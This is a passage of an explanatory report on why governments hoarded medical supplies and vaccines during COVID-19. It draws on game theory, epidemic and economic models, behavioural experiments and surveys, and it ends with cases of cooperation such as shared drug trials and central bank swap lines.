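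Governments may have failed to cooperate because they were willing to share but feared that others would not. Or they may have hoarded because they gained at other countries' expense, or wrongly believed that they would. Game theory helps to distinguish these explanations, which matters because building trust will not change the behaviour of a government that gains by hoarding no matter what others do.

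### Two games about export bans

Suppose two countries each make medical supplies the other needs. Each government must decide whether to allow or ban exports of its supplies without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice.

| Outcome for a government | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay open | 4 | 3 |
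| Both ban | 2 | 1 |
| It stays open alone | 0 | 0 |
| It bans alone | 3 | 4 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Let p be the probability that the other government stays open. Staying open then yields 4p on average, and banning yields 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so staying open is better only if p is above two thirds. Two governments that prefer open trade will therefore both impose bans if each sees only a 60 percent chance that the other will stay open.

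Trust is even harder to achieve among many countries. Suppose the payoffs were the same, but staying open benefited a country only if nine other exporters all stayed open too, and each decided independently. A government would then need to be about 96 percent sure that each of the others would stay open before it did the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other government stays open with probability p, staying open yields an expected 3p points and banning yields 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Banning is always better by one point, whatever the value of p. Both governments therefore ban, and each gets 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both stayed open.

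The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, governments can reassure each other by publishing their stocks and letting outsiders check them. A promise alone is less convincing, because even a government that plans a ban does better if the other stays open (3 instead of 2), so it has reason to make the same promise. A shared stockpile would also help as insurance. If it raised the payoff for staying open alone from 0 to 1, the required probability that the other government stays open would fall from two thirds to one half.

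The same stockpile would not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a country would still do at least as well by banning exports as by allowing them. Governments would need a penalty for banning exports, or a reward for allowing them, worth more than one point.

Repeated dealings can have the same effect if each government stays open only as long as the other does. A government that bans now gets 4 this round but only 1 in every later round, while one that stays open gets 3 each round. Staying open is worthwhile if the government values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But pandemics are rare, a minister may not be in office for the next one, and Pelc found little sign of retaliation in 2020.

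### Which decisions fit which game

Many economists saw the export bans of 2020 as a prisoner's dilemma. Equitable Growth's *Global medical trade in the time of the coronavirus pandemic* calls them "a near perfect example" of one. *Sicken Thy Neighbor Trade Policy* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds that international supply chains make the dilemma worse, because mask and ventilator producers need inputs from abroad.

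Supply chains could also turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. A country that bans exports of filter fabric, for example, might halt production at the foreign factory that supplies its finished masks. If this cut the payoff for banning alone from 4 to 2.5, staying open would become the better choice whenever the other side was more than two thirds likely to stay open too.

*(Unintended) Consequences of export restrictions on medical goods during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Grassia, Mangioni and colleagues, 2020) models how export bans spread shortages between countries. It builds a network of 148 countries from 2018 trade data, then removes the trade flows that governments banned between January and April 2020. In the model, a country that loses imports cuts its own exports to make up the shortfall, which passes the shortage on to its customers.

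One study found that 28 countries banned exports of protective garments, and that each would have gained if it had been the only one. But with all 28 bans in place, 18 of the countries had fewer garments than they would have had with no bans. The United States would have had a surplus equal to 6 percent of its imports if it had acted alone, but had a shortfall of about 11 percent when the others acted too.

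Unlike these results, another finding does not look like a prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers removed one country at a time from the list of those with bans, the country that stayed open was barely worse off. Russia's shortfall rose only from 28.3 to 28.5 percent of its imports. Net exporters lost a surplus but still had as many garments as in normal times. Grassia and colleagues conclude that there was little economic reason for the bans. If so, many governments misjudged their own interests when they imposed them.

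However, a country that "stays open" in this model still hoards without a formal ban, because it serves its own buyers first and reduces exports when its imports fall. A government that let its manufacturers sell to the highest bidder abroad might have lost much more. The model also leaves out the surge in demand and the need for foreign parts, and the researchers expect that both would make bans more harmful. Their results are most persuasive for a country like the United States, whose exports of protective garments were worth only a tenth of its imports. It had little to gain from a ban and a lot to lose if others did the same. Large exporters such as Vietnam and Thailand gained even when others imposed bans.

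EU members' export bans against one another in March 2020 look more like a stag hunt. Germany repealed its ban four days after the EU introduced shared export controls at its external border, as one would expect if it mainly needed assurance that other members would cooperate. But EU institutions were also pressing members to lift their bans, which may explain the repeal.

Joining COVAX also partly resembled a stag hunt. Center for Policy Impact (2020) pointed out that every rich country that joined would spread the financial risk of new factories and increase the number of doses the scheme could buy. Joining was therefore worth more to each country if others joined. But members could still sign their own contracts, and an early contract was valuable whatever other countries did. For this reason, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs compares rich countries' position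 to a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither game describes relations between rich and poor countries well, because both assume that each side has something to withhold, and poor countries had no vaccine with which to reward or punish anyone. Welsh therefore thinks the central problem was the unequal distribution of capacities and vulnerabilities, and that free riding mattered less. Rich countries would lose by hoarding only if the continuing pandemic elsewhere harmed them through imported infections, new variants or lost trade. Researchers have used epidemic and economic models to estimate that harm.

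### How many lives more vaccine or fairer sharing could have saved

A counterfactual model simulates what would have happened under a different policy. The epidemic models divide each population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered people, and calculate how many people move between them over time. Researchers adjust a model until it reproduces the number of deaths that occurred, then change the vaccine supply and run it again.

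*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many deaths vaccines prevented in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, in the year to 8 December 2021. The estimate is 14.4 million if the model is fitted to officially reported deaths, or 19.8 million if it is fitted to excess deaths. Both figures are probably too high, because the model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would have kept restrictions for longer.

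"Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination" uses excess deaths to estimate that another 156,900 people would have survived if each of COVAX's donor-funded members had fully vaccinated 20 percent of its eligible population. If every country had reached WHO's target of 40 percent, the figure would have been 599,300. This is only 3 percent of the deaths that vaccines prevented worldwide, but in low-income countries meeting the target would have more than doubled the number prevented, from about 180,000 to 380,000. The model scales up each country's actual campaign without changing when it began, so an earlier supply would probably have saved more lives.

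*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) examined the effects of vaccination rate and timing in 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries. If these countries had vaccinated people at the American rate, they would have avoided between 54 and 94 percent of their COVID-19 deaths in the year to 1 October 2021. If they had started on 14 December 2020, as the United States did, but received no extra doses, they would have avoided between 6 and 50 percent. Morocco would have benefited most from an early start, because it had a lot of vaccine but began about two months after the United States.

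These figures measure the harm from having too little vaccine or getting it too late. They do not show how much of that harm rich countries caused, because neither model subtracts the extra doses from another country's supply. Gozzi and colleagues acknowledge ignoring the limit on world supply, but note that countries wasted hundreds of millions of doses during the period.

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) keeps the world's vaccine supply fixed and changes only who receives it. In its most generous scenario, 152 countries pool all their vaccine from the start of 2021 and divide it according to how many people each still has to vaccinate. This prevents 295.8 million infections and 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year. Deaths fall by 39 percent in low-income countries and about 25 percent in lower-middle-income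 ones, but in high-income countries infections rise by about 43 percent and deaths by about 22 percent.

By this estimate, hoarding caused many more deaths elsewhere than it prevented in rich countries. If rich countries share their vaccine and also lift their restrictions more slowly, deaths worldwide fall from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, nearly three times the reduction from sharing alone. However, the model does not include the economic and social harm of longer restrictions.

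The larger benefit also depends on an assumption about variants. Moore and colleagues link how easily the virus spreads to the total number of past infections worldwide, based on the course the pandemic took. In their simulations, the more contagious Delta variant does not appear before about 35 percent of people have been infected. This rule is based on a single pandemic, and variants arise partly by chance. If Delta had emerged anyway, the benefit would have been smaller. Their claim that sharing by need has "beneficial effects for all" is therefore much less certain than their finding that it would have saved lives in poor countries.

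The benefit of sharing vaccines depended heavily on timing. Much of it remained if each country vaccinated its over-65s before sharing, but most of it disappeared if countries waited until everyone over 40 had received two doses. Few countries reached that point before mid-2021, and by then many poor countries had already had large waves of infection. This supports sharing as soon as a country has protected its most vulnerable people.

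Fairer sharing could not make up for the shortage of vaccine. In *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity*, Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023) estimate that even if vaccine had been distributed equally, the share of the world's people with access to it would have had to be 32 percent higher to stop the pandemic.

### Would rich countries have gained by sharing?

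Some models find that rich countries would have protected their own people by sharing vaccines. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (2023) estimates that more active sharing would have prevented 16.7 million infections and 82,000 deaths in high-income countries, because the fall in imported cases would have outweighed the rise in local ones. *To Give or Not To Give* (2023) identifies realistic situations in which a country minimizes its own deaths by donating vaccine before using any itself. *International Vaccine Allocation* (2023), however, finds that sharing can greatly reduce total deaths while slightly increasing deaths in the donor country, and that it only occasionally reduces the donor's deaths.

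These results differ from those of Moore and colleagues partly because the models connect countries in different ways. Their model links countries through variants and shared doses, but not through infected travellers. Including travellers makes sharing more attractive to a donor. However, imported cases matter most to a country with few infections of its own, and the virus was already widespread in most rich countries in 2021.

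*Vaccine nationalism and the dynamics and control of SARS-CoV-2* (Wagner, Saad-Roy and colleagues, 2021) includes both travel and variants in a simpler model with two regions, one of which controls the vaccine. If conditions in either region favour viral adaptation, the virus may become more contagious in both. In one comparison, the virus spreads 20 percent more easily in the poorer region. Keeping all the vaccine appears to help the richer region a lot when the two epidemics are modelled separately, but much less when they are connected. Even then, the richer region has slightly more cases over five years if it shares the vaccine equally.

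The results also depend on how immunity affects the virus's evolution, which was unclear in 2021. If new variants arise mainly in people whose immunity from an earlier infection has faded, leaving a region unvaccinated increases the danger for everyone. If they arise mainly in people whose vaccine protection has faded, sharing doses with a region where the virus spreads more easily could produce more variants. In some simulations, when the richer region kept every dose, it had its fewest severe cases and the poorer region had its most.

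Wagner and colleagues think that a richer and a poorer region would probably both gain if the richer one promptly gave away its surplus vaccine. Their model assumes that every shared dose slows the donor's own vaccination campaign, but giving away doses that a country cannot use does not slow its campaign.

The evidence suggests that rich countries would have had more deaths at home if they had shared all vaccine doses equally from January 2021. Sharing doses after vaccinating their older people would have done them much less harm, and holding surplus doses probably harmed them somewhat.

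Donors may also withhold doses if they expect recipients to leave them unused. *Economic factors promoting vaccine nationalism in the face of viral evolution* models a country that makes vaccine and another that must pay to distribute it. In this model, the producer shares the amount it prefers only if distributing a dose costs the recipient less than the extra infections from declining it. In the paper's example, sharing breaks down when distributing one dose costs more than about 1.25 times as much as one infection. A self-interested donor could therefore have reason to pay for freezers and clinics abroad as well as vaccine.

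### The economic cost to rich countries

*The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021) examines how a vaccinated country is harmed through trade when other countries remain unvaccinated. It combines an epidemic model with data on 35 industries in 65 countries. An unvaccinated country buys fewer foreign goods and, when its workers fall ill or go into lockdown, supplies fewer parts to factories abroad. The table shows losses in 2021 compared with a world in which every country is vaccinated. The lower figures count only the fall in demand, while the higher ones also include shortages of parts and materials.

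| Vaccination and lockdowns | World loss, trillions of dollars | Rich economies' loss, trillions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries vaccinated immediately, poorer ones not at all, no lockdowns | 2.9 to 4.3 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| The same, with lockdowns in poorer countries when intensive care is full | 1.5 to 6.1 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| Rich countries vaccinated by mid-2021, half of people in poorer ones by year's end, with lockdowns | 1.8 to 3.8 | 0.4 to 1.9 |

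Rich economies bear 13 to 49 percent of the total loss, mainly because they are so large. That share equals 0.3 to 3.8 percent of their output, according to the tables that Çakmaklı and colleagues presented in February 2021. Poorer economies lose 6 to 18 percent of their output.

In early publicity for the study, Gavi reported possible losses of $9.2 trillion worldwide and $4.5 trillion in rich economies, well above the highest estimates in the April draft. Kalemli-Özcan, one of the study's economists, and her co-authors called their results upper-bound estimates in a VoxEU column. The model assumes that firms cannot replace missing suppliers, that workers do not move between industries and that vaccination immediately restores a country's economy. It also counts China and Russia among the rich economies because they had vaccines. The research foundation of the International Chamber of Commerce,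 a business organisation that favours open trade, supported the work.

*The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations*, by Çakmaklı and colleagues, compares these losses with the $38 billion cost of making two billion doses for COVAX. But those doses would have covered only 20 percent of the world's people, while the losses are measured against a world in which everyone is vaccinated. The study also does not estimate what rich countries would lose by giving up their own doses. Its findings support spending early on extra production, and a later version describes vaccinating poorer countries as a high-return investment for rich ones.

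### Ordinary behaviour for states

Many political scientists would not be surprised by the hoarding. Welsh expects rich countries to protect themselves in any outbreak, and *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism* (Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) observes that governments tend to follow their own interests in pandemics. Majalla's *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism*, an essay written before any vaccine had proved safe and effective, predicted that leaders would put their own populations first unless an enforceable international agreement prevented it.

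Hoarding can also make sense for a government even when the country would eventually gain by sharing. Sharing immediately means a longer wait for vaccine at home. The benefits, such as fewer variants and a faster recovery in trade, arrive later and also reach countries that gave nothing. Each rich country would therefore like the others to donate. Lampert, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2022), in *A game theoretic approach identifies conditions*, model whether the donations that would be best for rich countries as a group are stable when each country follows its own interest.

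A government's interests can also change after it makes a promise, which Welsh calls a commitment problem. In 2020, a minister who did not know which vaccines would work had good reason to support a shared pool, but much less reason once the country had successful vaccines under contract.

Governments have less reason to hoard as supply grows. *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?* treats scarcity as a necessary condition for vaccine nationalism. It says vaccine nationalism peaked in 2021 and subsided as production caught up with demand. Factories built before the next pandemic could shorten the period of scarcity even if governments trusted one another no more than they did in 2020.

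## Experiments and surveys on threat and cooperation between nations

Models of hoarding treat each country as a single player that puts its own people first. If voters demanded this, a more generous government might have lost office. But ministers may have been less generous than the public wanted. Researchers have studied public attitudes through experiments on how people treat foreigners and surveys about sharing vaccines.

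### Robbers Cave and its critics

The best-known experiment on shared goals took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon traded insults and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals did little to reduce the hostility, but it fell after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a stalled truck.

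The result of Sherif's camp experiment seems to support the common-enemy hypothesis, but critics have raised serious objections. The boys came from similar backgrounds and had no history of conflict, and the adults had engineered both the quarrel and the reconciliation. The experiment had no comparison group without shared tasks, so the hostility might have faded anyway. At a similar camp the year before, the boys had made friends before the staff separated them. They would not fight, and Sherif abandoned the study.

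The water problem also differed from a vaccine shortage, because everyone could drink once the boys had fixed the supply. Sherif thought that competition for scarce goods created hostility between groups. A pandemic gives countries both a shared goal and scarce goods to compete for, so his theory does not clearly predict whether they will unite.

### How people treat compatriots and foreigners

*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an online prisoner's dilemma with 18,411 people. Each participant decided 12 times how much of a small sum to give to a partner, with a different partner each time. The partner received double the amount given and faced the same choice. Partners were compatriots, foreigners or people whose nationality was not stated.

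People gave more to compatriots in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average gap was 0.22 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much individuals differed. The gap was about the same whether or not participants expected their choices to appear online. Participants seemed to favour compatriots rather than punish outsiders, though the game gave them no way to harm anyone.

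The experiment took place in December 2018, before the pandemic, but it includes one indirect test of threat. Favouritism was no stronger in nations with a heavier burden of infectious disease, but people in nations with more disease in their past gave less to everyone. This is only a correlation, and those nations differ in many other ways.

Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 Crisis and Hostility against Foreigners*, tested the effect of the virus more directly. They studied 2,186 Czech adults between 30 March and 1 April 2020, when the country was in lockdown with its borders closed. Participants could raise or lower a payment of 100 crowns (about $4) to various people, without gaining or losing money themselves. Before making these choices, a randomly chosen half spent about 13 minutes answering questions about the pandemic.

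Thinking about the virus cut the average payment to foreigners from 94 to 89 crowns. The effect was largest for people from the European Union, whose average payment fell by about 8 crowns. The share of participants who left an EU recipient with nothing rose from 6.2 to 9.3 percent. The first known Czech cases had come from Italy, so participants may have associated other Europeans with infection.

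This effect was much smaller than the existing favouritism. Across the whole sample, participants gave 133 crowns to an unspecified person in the Czech Republic and 92 to a foreigner. They also discriminated by ethnicity, giving a Roma person living in the Czech Republic less than any group of foreigners.

The evidence that the virus turned people against foreigners in particular is weak. Payments to some groups of fellow Czechs also fell slightly, and the difference between the effect on foreigners and the effect on an unspecified compatriot could have been due to chance. After correction for the 17 kinds of recipient tested, only the effect on EU citizens remained statistically significant. Bartoš and colleagues also corrected a coding error in their 2020 version, though their main finding held. They found no sign that thinking about the crisis made people more generous to anyone.

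Later American experiments had partly similar results. *Pandemic and prejudice* reports that reminding people of COVID-19 in August 2020 increased prejudice towards East Asian and Hispanic co-workers in an imagined workplace. In *Effects of COVID-19 related economic threat on political conservatism*, reminders of the economic damage increased xenophobia, but reminders of the danger to health did not. If that difference is real, fear for jobs may divide people more than fear of infection.

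### Public support for sharing vaccine

Surveys found more generosity. Between 24 November and 28 December 2020, researchers surveyed 8,209 adults in Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. In each country, 48 to 56 percent supported donating some of their government's vaccine to poor countries, according to the World Economic Forum's *Study* (2021), a summary by the researchers. Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than two to one, and the rest were undecided. More than 70 percent of supporters wanted to give at least a tenth of the stock.

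The researchers had adapted a question from the 2009 flu pandemic, when President Barack Obama pledged a tenth of the American vaccine supply to poor countries. Kumar, Quinn and colleagues (2012), in *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*, surveyed 2,079 American adults about such donations, including their timing. The 2020 researchers did not ask about timing, so a respondent could support donations but expect them to begin only after everyone at home had a dose.

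*Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* (Nair and Peyton, 2022) reports an April 2021 survey of 1,751 Americans. Sixty-seven percent said the United States should make sure it had enough vaccine for its own people even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. By then, more than 40 percent of American adults had received a dose.

Nair and Peyton also ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much weight people give to each detail when they choose between invented profiles that vary at random. Their respondents chose between pairs of possible vaccine recipients who differed in nationality, age, job and medical risk. Being American rather than from another country raised a recipient's chance of selection by 20 percentage points, and having a high rather than low risk of serious illness raised it by 19 points. Respondents therefore chose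 low-risk Americans (52 percent of the time) about as often as high-risk foreigners (49 percent). The penalty for being foreign was largest for Chinese recipients, at 26 points.

Europeans gave less weight to nationality in a similar experiment in six countries, reported in *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South*. Medical risk mattered more to them than nationality. Respondents in four of the countries tended to favour the candidate from a poor country, while Germans favoured compatriots. The researchers suggested that support for donating vaccines might have grown by the time they wrote up the results, because vulnerable Europeans had by then received at least one booster.

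Stoeckel, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked 2,019 Germans in October 2021 to choose between boosters at home and first and second doses abroad. More chose to send the doses abroad. In the main analysis, people over 55, who had more to gain from a booster, were less willing to share, but this difference was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for people's self-reported left-right politics.

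| Survey | What sharing would mean at home | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, seven rich countries, late 2020 | Giving up some doses, at no stated time | 48 to 56 percent in favour |
| Nair and Peyton, United States, April 2021 | Possibly too few doses for Americans | 67 percent put Americans first |
| Stoeckel and colleagues, Germany, October 2021 | Fewer boosters | 48 percent for doses abroad, 33 percent for boosters, 19 percent unsure |

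In these surveys, support for sharing was lower when it might leave compatriots without enough vaccine than when it affected only third doses. But the surveys differ in country, date and wording, and none tested the same question on the same people with and without a delay. They suggest that waiting reduced support for sharing but cannot show by how much.

The Chinese public also strongly supported sending vaccine abroad, even before China had reached herd immunity, according to *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines*. China had contained the virus by other means, so waiting for a dose was less dangerous there. Most respondents wanted China to supply vaccine directly to other countries, though they preferred that it give money through bodies such as the WHO.

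### Were governments less generous than their voters?

*Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) provides the best comparison between voters and a government. In September 2021, 10,525 people in Germany were asked how much money and how many vaccine doses their country should give under various conditions. The median answers were about €2 billion and 100 million doses, close to what the German government had committed. The public's median funding figure and the government's were both well below the €5 billion to €6 billion that Geissler and colleagues calculate as Germany's fair share, though about a third of respondents supported roughly €5 billion or more.

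Unlike free riders in game theory, these respondents wanted Germany to give more when other countries gave more, and the number of other donors made no difference. When Geissler and colleagues asked them to compare an older Indian woman with a younger German one, 57 percent gave the Indian woman equal or higher priority for vaccination.

Americans were more likely to support international agreements that included more countries. Support was about 11 percentage points higher for agreements with 170 participating countries than for those with 20. In a second survey of 4,214 people, respondents chose agreements costing the United States $6.25 billion 61 percent of the time, and those costing $100 billion 32 percent of the time. They also preferred sending aid to the countries most at risk over favouring American allies.

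In early 2021, then, most Americans agreed with their government's policy of vaccinating Americans first. Governments seem to have been less generous than their voters on boosters. In August 2021, WHO called for a pause in boosters so that doses could go to unvaccinated people abroad, but rich countries went ahead with them. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* attributes this partly to a belief that donations were unpopular and might lose governments votes. The survey by Stoeckel and colleagues suggests that this fear was exaggerated in Germany, at least while cases were falling and before Omicron appeared.

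Leaders might have built more support by explaining the shared danger, but experiments suggest the gains would have been small. Nair and Peyton told some Americans that unvaccinated countries could produce new variants, which raised an index of support for global vaccination by 0.12 standard deviations. A message about the economic benefits raised it slightly more, by 0.16, while one about Chinese and Russian vaccine diplomacy had no clear effect. In Germany, people who saw a video about variants donated 4 percentage points more of a small bonus.

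### Games about averting a shared loss

In a threshold game, members of a group must together contribute a set amount or lose most of their remaining money. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original version, in which six people each received €40 and had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. Only about half the groups reached the target, even when failure carried a 90 percent chance of losing everything they had left.

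*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a similar game played by 240 people at an Australian university. Each player had $40, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money for certain. Suppose the threshold is $120 and the other five players will give $100. The sixth does better by giving $20 and keeping $20 than by giving nothing and ending up with $4. But if the others give nothing, the sixth player cannot reach $120 alone and should keep the money. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which players mainly need confidence in one another.

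An uncertain threshold can turn the same game into a prisoner's dilemma. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted how much uncertainty this would take. To test the prediction, they had groups of ten buy chips to avert a loss of €15 per member. Each player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought also paid each member €0.05.

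If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the group has already reached that range, one more chip has a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that averts the loss. The chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to its buyer (€0.15 in expected savings plus the €0.05 payment). It is worth €2 to the whole group, so everyone gains if all keep buying, even though each player would do better by stopping. If the range is only ten chips wide, the same chip is worth about €1.55 to its buyer, so the buyer has a selfish reason to pay.

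| Threshold in chips | Approximate value of a €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that averted the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80 percent |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40 percent |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of ten chips and one of twenty, as calculated. Each condition had only ten groups, but the pattern is striking. Barrett and Dannenberg had earlier found, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), that cooperation did not collapse when players knew where the danger began but not how bad the disaster would be.

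The effect is weaker in repeated games. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015), all groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty generally worsened outcomes. When Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the design, groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster with a known threshold of $120, but a 42 percent chance when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240.

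Cooperation fell less than that drop suggests. Under the wide range, a perfectly united group would have done best to pay in about $107, which gave it only a 44 percent chance of escaping disaster. The groups paid $101 on average, far more than the roughly $11 that purely selfish players would have paid between them. Most of the extra disasters therefore came from the cost of insuring against such a wide range.

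Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their success rate was 61 percent, but the improvement over 42 percent could have been due to chance. Learning only that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help. Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. Players pledged less than they had proposed for the group as a whole, and then paid less than they had pledged.

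Inequality and communication also affect cooperation. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, a computer made three "poor" players pay the maximum for three rounds while three "rich" players paid nothing. Once everyone was free to choose, the rich players still paid much less than the poor ones. Groups did far better when members could announce what they planned to give, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication helped, even in culturally mixed groups.

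The evidence that thresholds and uncertainty make people selfish is mixed. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) ran a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced a threshold. People who depend on a shared resource may behave differently from students. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports conflicting findings on whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold helps players.

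There was no clear vaccination threshold for ending the pandemic. Geissler and colleagues cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's people had to be vaccinated, which rose to 80 or even 90 percent with the Delta variant. Vaccines then did not stop Omicron from spreading. A minister deciding whether to donate ten million doses could not expect that donation to be the one that ended the pandemic, but could easily see what the doses would do at home.

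### From individual players to governments

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Romano and colleagues used mainly imaginary money, and the most a participant could give away in one decision was worth 25 minutes of average pay. Using real money made no difference in the three countries where they tried it, but that is weak evidence about people's willingness to give up a vaccine during a deadly wave. Bartoš and colleagues carried out only 30 of their participants' choices, all involving recipients in the participant's own region, so no foreigner gained or lost any money.

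Unlike a study participant, a minister is giving away what belongs to other people and has a duty to them. Most voters may mildly favor donating vaccine without changing their vote over it, while a smaller number waiting anxiously for a dose might punish the government for donating. Officials who worried about this could have read the polls correctly and still decided not to share.

The players in threshold games also began as strangers, usually with equal resources, and wanted only to keep their money. A government may care whether a rival recovers first, which would make it less cooperative than the players were. But governments, unlike the players, can write binding contracts, inspect one another's stocks and penalise those who break their word. In the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, players made non-binding pledges under pseudonyms.

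## Where rival states did cooperate, in the pandemic and in other crises

Governments, unlike players in a laboratory game, entered 2020 already linked by institutions and agreements, some of which worked well. That spring, while governments were blocking mask shipments to one another, hospitals in dozens of countries joined a single drug trial and central banks lent each other hundreds of billions of dollars. These cases are evidence that the response was not a total failure, although few of them involved rival governments.

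### The genome and the scientist who published it

Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released the virus's genome in January 2020 without the Chinese government's permission, though people often cite the release as an act of Chinese cooperation. The team had privately warned the authorities about the virus before making the sequence public through Edward Holmes, a collaborator at the University of Sydney. The posting, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, is dated 10 January and lists part of China's national disease control agency among the partners, so the team was not working entirely outside the state.

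Officials ordered Zhang's laboratory closed. Kang (2024), in *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest*, dates the order to 6 January, before the sequence appeared. The South China Morning Post dated it to 12 January, which would make it look more like a punishment. Zhang later lost a post at the disease control agency. In April 2024 he slept outside his laboratory after guards locked him out. The centre that housed it said it had closed the rooms for renovation.

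The Chinese virologist Lili Ren had uploaded an almost identical sequence to an American government database two weeks earlier, on 28 December 2019, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency*. The committee's Republicans presented this as evidence of Chinese secrecy. But according to a letter from the US health department, reported by KRDO, the submission lacked required information, and staff asked Ren for it three days later. They never received it, and the database never published her sequence. It is unclear why Ren did not reply, though Chinese health officials were forbidding unauthorised publication at about that time.

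Vaccine developers could use the genome as soon as it was public. The American company Moderna and a US government institute began testing a vaccine in people on 16 March, according to *The Current Status and Challenges in the Development of Vaccines and Drugs*. That was about nine weeks after Zhang's team published the genome.

### Drug trials and vaccine partnerships

In March 2020 WHO started a trial called Solidarity to test whether four existing drugs kept hospital patients alive. Doctors entered a patient's details on a website, and a central computer randomly assigned the patient either a trial drug the hospital had in stock or none. This took only a few minutes, so overstretched hospitals could take part. Manufacturers donated the drugs. By the end of January 2021 the trial had recruited 14,304 patients at 454 hospitals in 35 countries, according to *Remdesivir and three other drugs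 for hospitalised patients with COVID-19* (2022).

Solidarity's results were mostly negative, but doctors learned from them which treatments to stop using. Three of the drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, showed no benefit. The fourth, remdesivir, did not help patients who were already on ventilators. Among patients not on ventilators, 11.9 percent of those assigned remdesivir died, compared with 13.5 percent of those not assigned it. Only a very large trial could detect such a small difference, and 83 percent of the deaths recorded in all randomised trials of the drug were among Solidarity's patients. American, British and European regulators had already approved remdesivir based on a trial with 1,062 patients.

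However, the most important early treatment came from a trial in one country, Britain. The RECOVERY trial recruited 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals in less than three months. On 16 June 2020 its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths, as *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* recounts. The benefit was greatest for patients on ventilators, whose death rate fell by about a third. A single national health service was large enough to produce a result that doctors everywhere could use.

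Much other research was fragmented. *Reflections on the Collaborative Fight Against COVID-19* describes a huge number of small trials that could not give reliable answers, and cites a count from early in the pandemic, when only 30 of 1,840 registered trials had reported results. Some scientists avoided this problem with platform trials, which test several treatments at once and add or drop them as evidence arrives. According to *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, six such trials recruited more than 100,000 patients. One of them, REMAP-CAP, grew from 13 countries to 21.

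Companies and universities also developed vaccines across borders. The American company Pfizer worked with BioNTech of Germany, and the British-Swedish company AstraZeneca worked with the University of Oxford. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences chapter describes this as collaboration "below the state level", much of it without formal coordination between governments. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Canada did help at the approval stage by sharing data from their reviews, but these were allied countries, and sharing data did not require them to give up doses.

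### Dollars from the Federal Reserve

Central banks moved the largest sums. In March 2020 companies and investors around the world rushed to get dollars, and the cost of borrowing them outside the United States rose sharply. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, responded through swap lines, which let foreign central banks exchange their own currencies for dollars and lend the dollars to banks at home. The central banks later reverse the exchange. The foreign central bank pays interest and bears the risk that a local bank will not repay.

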